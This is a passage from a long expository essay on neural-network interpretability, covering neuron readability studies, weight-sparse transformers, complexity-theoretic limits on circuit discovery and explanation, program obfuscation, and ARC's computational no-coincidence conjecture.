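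Earlier comparisons had suggested that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Much of that difference came from measuring the wrong quantity. Arora and colleagues found that the earlier work had measured the layer's output, after the network had mixed the neurons' activations together to add them to the residual stream. Measuring the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

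The result is also narrow, because the sentences followed simple templates and grammatical number is an easy property to isolate. Arora and colleagues did find small groups of neurons for intermediate steps in a harder task, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. But even a small circuit can be hard to understand, because knowing how many neurons matter doesn't explain what they do.

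Researchers can also change the model while keeping its performance roughly constant. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense one that predicted code about equally well. At the same task accuracy, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

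The string-closing circuit shows what a full interpretation can look like. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that its main components have to the rest of the network.

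A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on longer lists, because they dilute the average. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that the dense models use a similar algorithm, although different algorithms can fail on the same inputs. If the algorithm is the same, the models compute much the same thing but differ in how hard they are to interpret.

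Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes predictions worse. Making the whole model larger improves this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some units in the sparse models still had more than one meaning across the full training data. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, each of which took about a day's work, and had chosen those three because they looked simple.

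*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually. This is not true of dense models, even though their neurons have become easier to interpret.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues against Cammarata | Both judged neurons in language models | Model, rubric, tools and definition of success | From a median score of 0 to about 90 per cent with one main job |
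| InceptionV1 before and after | Size and training data | Architecture, and some of the tools | From almost no readable neurons in the last layer to 99–100 per cent |
| Arora and colleagues | Model, task and tests of a circuit | Quantity measured and method of estimating influence | Neuron circuits as small as those made of learned features |
| Gao and colleagues | Approximate skill at predicting code | Share of weights that are not zero | Circuits about 16 times smaller |

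Only Arora and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the tools. The changes to InceptionV1 and the sparse transformers show that architecture matters too. They also weigh against Bricken and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that changes of architecture could not make a language model's neurons fully readable. Bricken and colleagues had allowed only one neuron to be active at a time and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. Gao and colleagues limited the connections instead and got much better results, though they too fell short of one meaning per unit.

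*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an earlier architectural change that made more neurons readable but may have made other features harder to find. A model with a high share of readable neurons may therefore still hold important information elsewhere.

### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* reports three criticisms of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and said the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

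Potts's complaint was fairer in October than in November, when Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap published their measurements. Hilton's estimate is harder to answer. It does not contradict Cammarata's 90 per cent, because Cammarata counts neurons that have one main job, while Hilton is talking about how the model works. Every transistor in the MOS 6502 is a simple switch, but knowing this does not explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Cammarata's figures imply that about ten neurons in a circuit of 100 will lack a single main job, and the interpreter still has to work out how all 100 combine. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

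Another objection concerns the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretations matter most in unfamiliar situations, where people cannot already guess what a model will do. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an interpretation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

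This objection applies to several of the headline figures. A 2.9 per cent rise in average loss could conceal serious damage on rare inputs. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a smaller or different collection of texts might not have revealed. High scores on ordinary texts therefore leave open whether neurons are readable on unusual ones. The objection also applies to the low scores of 2023, because they came from a particular collection of texts.

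Researchers also still disagree about superposition. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the view that models use superposition, which makes their neurons polysemantic. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has a greater need for compression and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, a model can have readable neurons and a residual stream that is hard to read, so evidence about one does not settle whether the other is readable.

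The main alternative to interpreting neurons is to treat directions in a network's activity as features, with a greater distance along a direction meaning more of the feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. A label that is correct at one strength can therefore be wrong at another, although Hewitt built this direction deliberately, so it doesn't show how often such cases arise naturally. The same caution applies to neurons, because each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

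### What the earlier figures could support

The median score of 0 in 2023 was weak evidence that neurons are arbitrary mixtures with no describable roles. It would have been stronger if neurons with describable roles would probably have scored higher, but the later work gives reasons to doubt that. The tools of 2023 often ignored what neurons did to the output, and the "John" neuron shows how that could hide a simple role. Low scores were therefore likely whether or not the neurons had describable roles.

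The low scores had some value. Bricken and colleagues' rubric considered outputs, and its scorer still could not interpret the typical neuron. A one-layer model with 512 neurons may be less readable than a large modern one. The most direct test would be to apply the methods of 2026 to the one-layer model and to GPT-2, and the 2023 rubric to Qwen. If the old models remained unreadable under the new methods, the low scores would have been accurate for those models and misleading only about others.

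The same history weakens the idea that unreadable neurons are a sign that a model computes something deep. Some of the puzzling cases turned out to involve a V shape, the name "John" and the abbreviation "diy". These ordinary regularities had looked mysterious because people were asking the wrong question about them.

High scores do not show which algorithm a model uses either. A model that had memorised a list of facts and a model that worked the answers out could both contain a perfectly readable neuron that adds "John" whenever the answer is John. To tell the two models apart, researchers need to know how the neurons combine and how the model handles inputs it has not seen, which the share of neurons with one main job does not measure.

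## What complexity theory proves about interpreting networks

Better tools account for part of the rise in readable neurons since 2023, so even better ones might go further. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much work it takes to solve problems, sets some limits on how far they can go. It can show that no method will quickly answer certain questions about every possible network. Each of these theorems concerns a precisely stated question, so its relevance depends on how closely that question matches what someone interpreting a network wants to know.

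### P, NP and worst cases

The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Sorting is in P, since selection sort makes fewer than n² comparisons for n items. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, although finding that evidence may take much longer.

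The standard example is satisfiability. Given a formula that joins true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT, the problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes it true. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings, so trying them all is infeasible once n reaches a few hundred.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do. If they do, no polynomial-time method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. This is worst-case hardness, so many instances can still be easy. Engineers solve large satisfiability problems every day, though their programs still fail on some that come up in practice.

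### Building a formula into a network

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show how to turn any such formula into a network of ordinary neurons. Write relu(s) for the usual neuron function, which replaces a negative sum s with zero, and let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then:

- NOT x is relu(1 − x).
- x AND y is relu(x + y − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1.
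- x OR y is the same as NOT (NOT x AND NOT y), so it needs only the two operations above.

As a small example, imagine a museum with four junctions in a row, A, B, C and D, joined by three corridors. The curator wants a guard at one end or the other of every corridor. If a is 1 when there is a guard at A, and so on, the requirement is (a OR b) AND (b OR c) AND (c OR d). After combining some of the operations, four neurons are enough:

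u₁ = relu(1 − a − b), u₂ = relu(1 − b − c), u₃ = relu(1 − c − d)

output = relu(1 − u₁ − u₂ − u₃)

Each u is 1 if its corridor is unguarded. With guards at B and C, all three are 0 and the output is 1. With a guard only at B, u₃ is 1 and the output is 0.

With no guards, the network outputs 0. Can changing at most two inputs change that output? It can exactly when two guards can cover the museum, as they can here. For an arbitrary plan of junctions and corridors, deciding whether k guards are enough is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. A computer can quickly convert any plan into a network, so a fast way to decide whether changing at most k inputs can change any given network's output would also give a fast way to solve vertex cover, and therefore every problem in NP.

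The museum network is easy to understand. Each neuron in its first layer checks whether one particular corridor is unguarded, and the last neuron checks that none are. The same description would be correct for a museum with 10,000 corridors. An interpreter can know exactly how this network works without knowing the smallest change that would alter its output, just as people can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move.

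For a network that accepts only the inputs on a stored list, with one neuron for each entry, it is easy to find the smallest change that would make it accept a rejected input. An interpreter can compare the input with every entry and count the differences. Finding that change is harder for the previous network, which applies a compact rule, so the difficulty of the question is not a reliable sign that a network has merely memorised its answers.

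### Four questions about a model's decisions

Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that uses a model to reject papers, and an author who demands an explanation. They define four queries that an explanation might answer, for models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1:

- *Minimum change*: could changing at most k inputs reverse the decision?
- *Checking a sufficient reason*: do these particular inputs, such as a length of over 10 pages and a small font, guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are?
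- *Minimum sufficient reason*: is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees the decision?
- *Counting completions*: with some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest lead to acceptance?

They then compare three kinds of model: decision diagrams, linear classifiers and neural networks. A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one input at each step and never tests the same input twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. The neural networks have at least one layer of neurons between input and output.

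| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly, as every "yes" answer does in NP. Checking a claimed sufficient reason fits this definition because one setting of the other inputs that reverses the decision refutes the claim. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply, and researchers believe that the hardest of them are harder than anything in NP. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to NP problems, and researchers believe these are harder still.

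Minimum change is easy for a linear classifier because each input contributes separately to the total. Suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the threshold is 0, and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. The total is 1, so the classifier accepts. Turning off the first input would lower the total by 3, turning on the second would lower it by 5, and turning off the third would raise it by 2. The most damaging single change is to the second input, which brings the total to −4 and reverses the decision. When k changes are allowed, the interpreter makes the k most damaging ones. This shortcut fails in a network because the effect of one change can depend on all the others.

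By this measure, networks are harder to interpret than decision diagrams on all four queries, and harder than linear classifiers on three. Barceló and colleagues present the measure as a formal counterpart to common beliefs about which models are interpretable, and do not claim that it is the right definition of interpretability. How it ranks models also depends on the query.

### Readable models with hard questions

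Some models that people usually call interpretable are on the hard side of the table. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, although anyone can follow a path through a tree and see why it gave its answer. The path is a sufficient reason, but a shorter one may exist that does not correspond to any path, and finding it requires a search.

In general, counting completions exactly is as hard for a linear classifier as for a network. But polynomial-time methods can count them exactly for linear classifiers whose weights are small whole numbers, and can approximate the count well for any linear classifier. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for networks.

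*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extended the analysis to generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input and are popular because people can plot each contribution as a curve. When each input takes one of a few fixed values, minimum changes and minimum sufficient reasons are easy to find, but checking whether an additive classifier ever needs a given input is coNP-complete. The same check is in P when the inputs vary continuously and the curves are smooth, even though the model is just as easy to read in both cases. An input matters only if the others can bring the total close enough to the threshold for that input to change the classification. With fixed values, this means searching for a combination that adds up to nearly the right amount. With continuous inputs and smooth curves, the other inputs can reach every total between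 a lowest and a highest, so finding those two totals is enough.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a trained decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On the 510 distinct held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every decision. Over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, 15 blocks were needed. For circuits in general, checking that even one input variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete. The check was feasible for this tree because each leaf covers a simple box of input values, and comparing the boxes shows which blocks are needed without running the tree on billions of inputs.

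### The search for circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many questions that interpreters ask about a network's internal parts. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are switched off. Deciding whether a network has one with at most k neurons is NP-complete if the circuit must match the network on a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it must match on every input.

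The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, the circuit can be a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one, or the method can occasionally fail. Adolfi and colleagues found similar hardness for the questions behind common experiments, such as which few neurons to switch off, or overwrite with their values from another input, to change the output.

It remains easy to find the neurons that are strongly active on every input in one set and weakly active on every input in another, because an experimenter only has to run the network on both sets and compare. As the previous section described, researchers can now label most neurons but know much less about how the neurons combine. The theorems show a similar pattern, with an easy problem about individual neurons and hard ones about combinations, but they do not show that this hardness is why researchers have been slower to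 understand combinations in practice.

Adolfi and colleagues also found a useful compromise, the quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the output and contains at least one identified neuron whose removal would break it, but it may also contain neurons it doesn't need. One can be found by switching off neurons one after another, in any order. The output is right with no neurons off and presumably wrong with all of them off, so at some point removing one more neuron must turn it from right to wrong. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that many practical methods succeed because they find circuits of this kind, which would also explain why those circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

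*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network of six parts to distinguish stronger kinds of minimality. The network takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and combines its parts by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first part computes x₂, the second and third compute x₁, the fourth and fifth compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the sixth is always 0. Repeated parts cancel, so the output is always x₂.

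| Circuit | What happens when parts are removed |
|---|---|
| All six parts | Removing the first breaks the circuit, but removing the sixth does not |
| Parts 1, 2 and 3 | Removing any one breaks it, but removing both 2 and 3 does not |
| Parts 2 and 4 | Removing either or both breaks it |
| Part 1 | This is the smallest possible circuit |

The last two circuits compute the same function with different algorithms. Part 1 copies x₂, while parts 2 and 4 recover it by cancelling x₁ from a mixture. Both circuits are present in the network, and neither contains a removable part, so even a perfect search would find two circuits rather than a single one.

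Hadad and colleagues also found circuits that provably match the model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Their method places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gives both the same input, and uses a verification program to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The method produced such circuits for standard vision models from verification research, where tiny changes to the input could break circuits that researchers had tested only on samples. The guarantees hold only in the chosen regions, and the algorithms that need less computation guarantee only the weaker kinds of minimality.

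Another approach is to design networks that make the questions easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, used a separate small network for each input and added up the results. With an ordinary network, the number of verification runs needed to find a smallest sufficient set of inputs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With the additive design, a preparatory step ranks the inputs by how much each could change the result, and the number of runs after that grows only logarithmically.

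Researchers can also settle for an approximate answer. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied a language model with more than 79,000 internal connections. Sun scored each connection by how much the model's performance changed without it, rather than searching for the best of more than 2^79,000 possible subsets. This is feasible, but it can miss connections that matter only in combination.

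### Why Rice's theorem does not apply directly

People sometimes cite a more sweeping result, Rice's theorem. If the functions of some programs have a property and those of others don't, no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's function has the property. For example, no general test can determine whether a program always outputs an even number. The proof relies on programs that may run forever, because such a test could be used to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

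A finite network on a finite set of inputs always stops, so in principle someone can run it on every input, record the results and read off any property of its function. Even when a ReLU network's inputs vary continuously, verification programs can answer many questions about it exactly, because the network is made of finitely many linear pieces. Rice's theorem does apply to an idealised language model that can write itself unlimited notes, since such a system could run any program.

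Running a network on every input is seldom practical. A network with 100 binary inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible input combinations, and running them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. The obstacle for finite networks is therefore computing time, so the relevant results are ones like those of Barceló and colleagues.

Rice's theorem also applies only to questions about the function a program computes. Many questions about the program's steps are decidable, such as whether it reads its second input within the first 100 steps. The theorem therefore does not show that it is impossible to identify a program's algorithm, even if the program might never stop.

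### What the theorems assume

Proving that a query is NP-complete requires no unproved assumption, but concluding that no efficient method exists for it requires assuming that P differs from NP. Most of the conclusions above depend on that assumption or a similar one about another pair of classes.

The results on shallow networks and small circuits rest on a different assumption, about how running time depends on a parameter of the problem. For some NP-complete problems, the part of the running time that grows explosively depends only on a parameter that may be small. In vertex cover, for example, the time needed with k guards is roughly 2ᵏ times the size of the plan, so 10 guards are manageable even in a huge museum. Researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems have no method of this kind. Adolfi and colleagues show that many circuit queries are W[1]-hard even when the parameters include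 the network's depth or the circuit's size. Barceló and colleagues use a related hierarchy of classes to argue that minimum change is harder for deeper networks. In one comparison, networks with 36 layers are harder than networks with 6, provided that the hierarchy does not collapse and the weights have limited precision.

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that the time needed to solve satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables, even for formulas with only three variables per clause. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which rules out polynomial time but would allow, say, 2^√n. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved the hypothesis by finding a method whose running time grows more slowly than every exponential in the number of variables.

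| Conclusion | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method finds minimum changes or smallest sufficient circuits in every network | P differs from NP | None |
| Shallow networks and small circuits do not make circuit queries easy | W[1]-hard problems lack methods of the kind described above | It removes one argument for the assumption but does not refute it |
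| Minimum change is harder for some deeper networks | The hierarchy of classes does not collapse | It does not refute the assumption |
| Minimum change takes exponential time in the number of inputs | Exponential Time Hypothesis | The assumption is false |

People could once have derived the stronger claim in the last row by combining the museum construction with the hypothesis. That argument no longer works, and neither do other arguments that use the hypothesis to prove lower bounds on interpretability queries.

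The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. No interpreter can therefore use it to find a circuit. But the refutation does show that people can be wrong about how hard a problem is even after decades of failing to find a better method, which is a reason for some caution about the remaining assumptions.

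### Programs made unreadable on purpose

The theorems so far concern questions that are hard to answer, but a program can also be made hard to read. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can make useful sense of the code, while keeping its function the same. Ideally, the new code would reveal nothing beyond what people could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice.

Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can achieve this ideal for every program. Their proof begins with two long secret numbers, α and β, and two programs:

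- Program C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program's code as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

Someone who can only run C and D on chosen inputs will almost certainly never guess α, so they cannot tell C from a program that always outputs 0. If they have the code of both programs, they can run D on C's code and get 1, which proves that C does not always output 0. This test works however thoroughly the code is obfuscated, because obfuscation does not change what the programs output. Barak and colleagues combined the pair into a single program and extended the argument to circuits, which cannot take inputs larger than a fixed size.

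This is mildly encouraging for people trying to interpret networks, because it proves that a program's code can reveal more than any amount of experimenting with its inputs. But the programs in the proof were designed so that their code would reveal more, and the theorem leaves open whether an obfuscator could hide nearly everything about ordinary programs.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test should be able to tell, noticeably better than by guessing, which of them an obfuscated program came from. The obfuscated code therefore reveals nothing useful beyond what every program of that size and function reveals.

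Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021). Their construction is secure if four problems are hard enough:

- solving linear equations when a small fraction of them contain random errors
- solving linear equations when nearly all of them contain small errors, an assumption that the three later managed to do without
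- a problem about certain algebraic groups with an operation that combines their elements in pairs
- telling truly random bits from the output of a very simple generator, each of whose output bits depends on only a few bits of a secret seed

Cryptographers had studied these problems, or closely related ones, for years before the construction. Nobody has proved that any of them is hard, and such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. A large quantum computer could break the assumption about groups.

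The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects the last of the four most directly, because finding the generator's seed is a satisfiability problem. The construction assumes that attacks take at least 2 to the power of nᵋ steps for some positive ε, which may be small. A satisfiability method that takes 2 to the power of n/log n steps would refute the hypothesis but would still take far more than 2 to the power of √n steps. The refutation alone therefore does not disprove the assumption, though a much faster method for satisfiability could.

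The construction was theoretical and required far too much computation for large programs, but it applies to neural networks in principle. Someone could write a network as a circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and use Barceló and colleagues' method to turn the result back into a network.

### What follows from sharing a function

Obfuscation shows that two programs can compute the same function even though one is readable and the other is not. Readability is therefore not a property of the function, and nobody can tell from a program's unreadability alone whether its function is trivial or profound. Even without cryptography, a programmer can make code unreadable to most people by giving every variable a meaningless name and adding thousands of pointless steps. Cryptographic obfuscation can make code unreadable to every efficient interpreter, including an AI far better at reading code than any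 person.

The argument shows only that unreadability cannot prove whether a program's function is trivial. Unreadability would still be evidence of triviality if it were more common among programs with trivial functions, but the theorems do not establish whether it is. The length of an obfuscated program does not show whether its function is trivial either, because it can vastly exceed the function's description length, the number of bits needed to state the function exactly.

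The argument is about functions, and the dispute over whether there is "nothing there" is mostly about algorithms and representations. Suppose someone obfuscates merge sort and selection sort, after padding them to the same size and fixing the length of the lists. No efficient test can now tell which obfuscated program came from merge sort. Whether merge sort is still in there depends on how the obfuscator works:

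- An obfuscator with unlimited time could go through all programs of the right size in alphabetical order and output the first one with the right function. It would produce the same program from both originals, so no trace of either algorithm would survive.
- An obfuscator could instead carry the original program inside the new one in encrypted form, as the cryptographers' constructions broadly do. Someone with the secret keys could recover it.

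An obfuscator that keeps merge sort in encrypted form and one that replaces it can both meet the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation. An interpreter who lacks the keys and fails to find merge sort might be unable to tell whether it is absent or encrypted. Even the program that contains the encrypted merge sort takes many steps that merge sort does not, so obfuscation does change the algorithm, but the new algorithm still sorts every list correctly.

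Scrambling a representation can also leave it usable by the network. Suppose one layer passes 1,000 numbers to the next with no other step in between. An engineer can replace them with 1,000 random mixtures of the same numbers and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing. The mixtures will be much harder to interpret one at a time, but the next layer still recovers and uses everything it used before. The mixtures therefore represent whatever the original numbers represented for the rest of the network.

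These examples show that a system can contain an algorithm or representation even if nobody can read it. They don't show that being unreadable is evidence of one, because an obfuscator can scramble a useless program as easily as an ingenious one.

### Whether trained networks resemble these cases

One objection to this whole section is that the theorems may have little to do with real networks if those networks are neither worst cases nor deliberately scrambled. Training does not build networks to encode museum plans, and it does not encrypt the networks it produces.

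The objection holds against anyone who cites a hardness theorem to explain why a particular network has been hard to interpret. If P differs from NP, NP-hardness shows that no efficient method works on every network, but a method nobody has tried may still work easily on that one. The difficulty can also come from a mistake in method, as with the oversized neuron circuits in the previous section, whose size came largely from measuring the wrong quantity and not from the hardness of the search.

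The comparison with cryptography is even weaker. An obfuscator depends on secret keys and exact calculation, and a small mistake can ruin the program. Training adjusts weights gradually, and researchers can often remove or alter parts of the finished network without destroying its performance. It would be surprising if training regularly produced anything like encryption by accident.

Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about which networks training produces to assume anything more favourable. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the experiments so far are evidence against this, because current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that fail on new inputs. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. Even if every circuit were easy to find, methods would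 disagree if they measured different things or used different standards of success. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also report that verification programs have been handling larger networks each year, although the problem these programs solve is NP-hard.

Still, a network can be unreadable without anyone having scrambled it. The deep layers of the original InceptionV1 were hard to interpret because of a fault in how they learned. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example from outside neural networks. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable, and a team of experts rewrote it before publication. That first version contained a correct argument, which nobody had tried to hide.

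The objection also affects what we can conclude from a network's opacity. If trained networks are unlike the hard cases, complexity theory doesn't explain why we fail to interpret them, and repeated failures by good methods on small networks would be more informative. If they are like the hard cases, we should expect to fail whether a network has learned a general algorithm or many special rules, unless one of the two tends to produce harder questions. The museum network and the stored list suggest that compact rules sometimes produce harder questions, but a single pair of invented networks is a poor guide to what training produces.

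Theorems about typical trained networks would settle more than theorems about all possible ones. To prove them, researchers would need an exact description of the networks that training tends to produce, which they do not have. They would also have to define what counts as finding an explanation. The same difficulty arises for the no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns whether surprising behaviour always has a reason that someone could check.

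## Whether surprising performance must have an explanation

Mathematicians often believe unproved statements. For example, most expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's explanation for this belief. If 11 per cent of the digits were 3s, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless something about π caused the surplus, and there is no sign of such a cause. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

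The reason can be an informal argument rather than a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good informal explanation for this, but the proof that the Center mentions assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wants to apply the principle to neural networks. A trained network performs far better than one with random weights. If the principle is right, something about the trained weights accounts for the difference, whether or not anyone can find it. ARC stated this belief as a mathematical conjecture so that people could try to prove or refute it.

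### The conjecture about reversible circuits

A reversible circuit consists of small gates that never give the same output for two different inputs, so anyone can work backwards from the circuit's output to its input. ARC's conjecture is about reversible circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

Suppose n is 10, so that the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of the corresponding outputs has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of ending in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none of them does is

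(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024) ≈ 10^(−445)

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input's final zeros into ones, so the output can't end in zeros.

An unlikely event needs no special reason if it has had enough opportunities to happen. Hilton, of ARC, gives the example of ten-bit descriptions, which can pick out 1,024 possibilities. If each possibility has a 1 per cent chance of being realised, about ten of them will be. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate is one of 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. At n = 10, the choice of gates alone gives about 10^4,605 circuits, so a great many should have the property by luck. At n = 20, however, the chance that a random circuit has the property is about 10^(−455,000), and there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so luck should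 not produce even one.

ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a program, the verifier, that receives a circuit and an advice string, which is a message that can point out structure in the circuit. The verifier runs in polynomial time, the advice has polynomial length, and two conditions hold:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice string makes the verifier accept.
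- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

The second condition lets the verifier accept some circuits that lack the property. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is therefore about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Some circuits of this kind will have the property, so the verifier has to accept them when given advice that identifies the untouched bits. It may then also accept similar circuits that lack the property, because the advice is only evidence that a circuit might have the property, not proof that it does.

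In an early draft, ARC used circuits with a single output bit and defined the surprising property as the output always being 1. A verifier could test for that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Property P is harder to test by sampling, because a single exception among 2²ⁿ inputs makes it false.

### Why 99 per cent matters

If the second condition covered every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever "yes" answers to a problem have quickly checkable evidence, "no" answers do too. Any formula with n variables can be turned into a circuit with three blocks of n bits. The circuit treats the first block as a setting of the variables. If that setting makes the formula true, the circuit changes nothing, and if not, it flips every bit in the last block. A last block of zeros therefore stays all zeros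 only when the setting makes the formula true, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no setting makes it true. If a verifier never made a mistake, every unsatisfiable formula would then have quickly checkable evidence that it is unsatisfiable.

Most computer scientists think that NP and coNP differ, and ARC's researchers agree. They expect the weaker conjecture to be true because almost all random objects look random. The verifier only has to detect something unusual that could have produced the property, such as an odd mixture of gates.

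*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* suggests that the gap between the two statements may be smaller than it looks. It shows how to turn a verifier that wrongly accepts up to 1 per cent of random circuits into one that wrongly accepts an arbitrarily small fraction, given an extra assumption about the ways of converting one problem into another. Anyone who accepts that assumption but doubts that such accurate verifiers exist should therefore doubt the original conjecture too, and the paper's author leans towards thinking it false. But the more accurate verifiers may need exponentially more time as the fraction shrinks, so the argument does not derive NP = coNP from the conjecture. Hilton finds the stronger version plausible, and expects to lose little confidence in the principle if someone proves the link without the assumption.

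### The case against the principle

Other critics think that most mathematical facts have no reason. They appeal to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, according to which the only way to learn what many simple systems do is to run them. A program may stop after exactly 100 steps, and there may be no further explanation of why. These critics also cite Kurt Gödel's result that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs.

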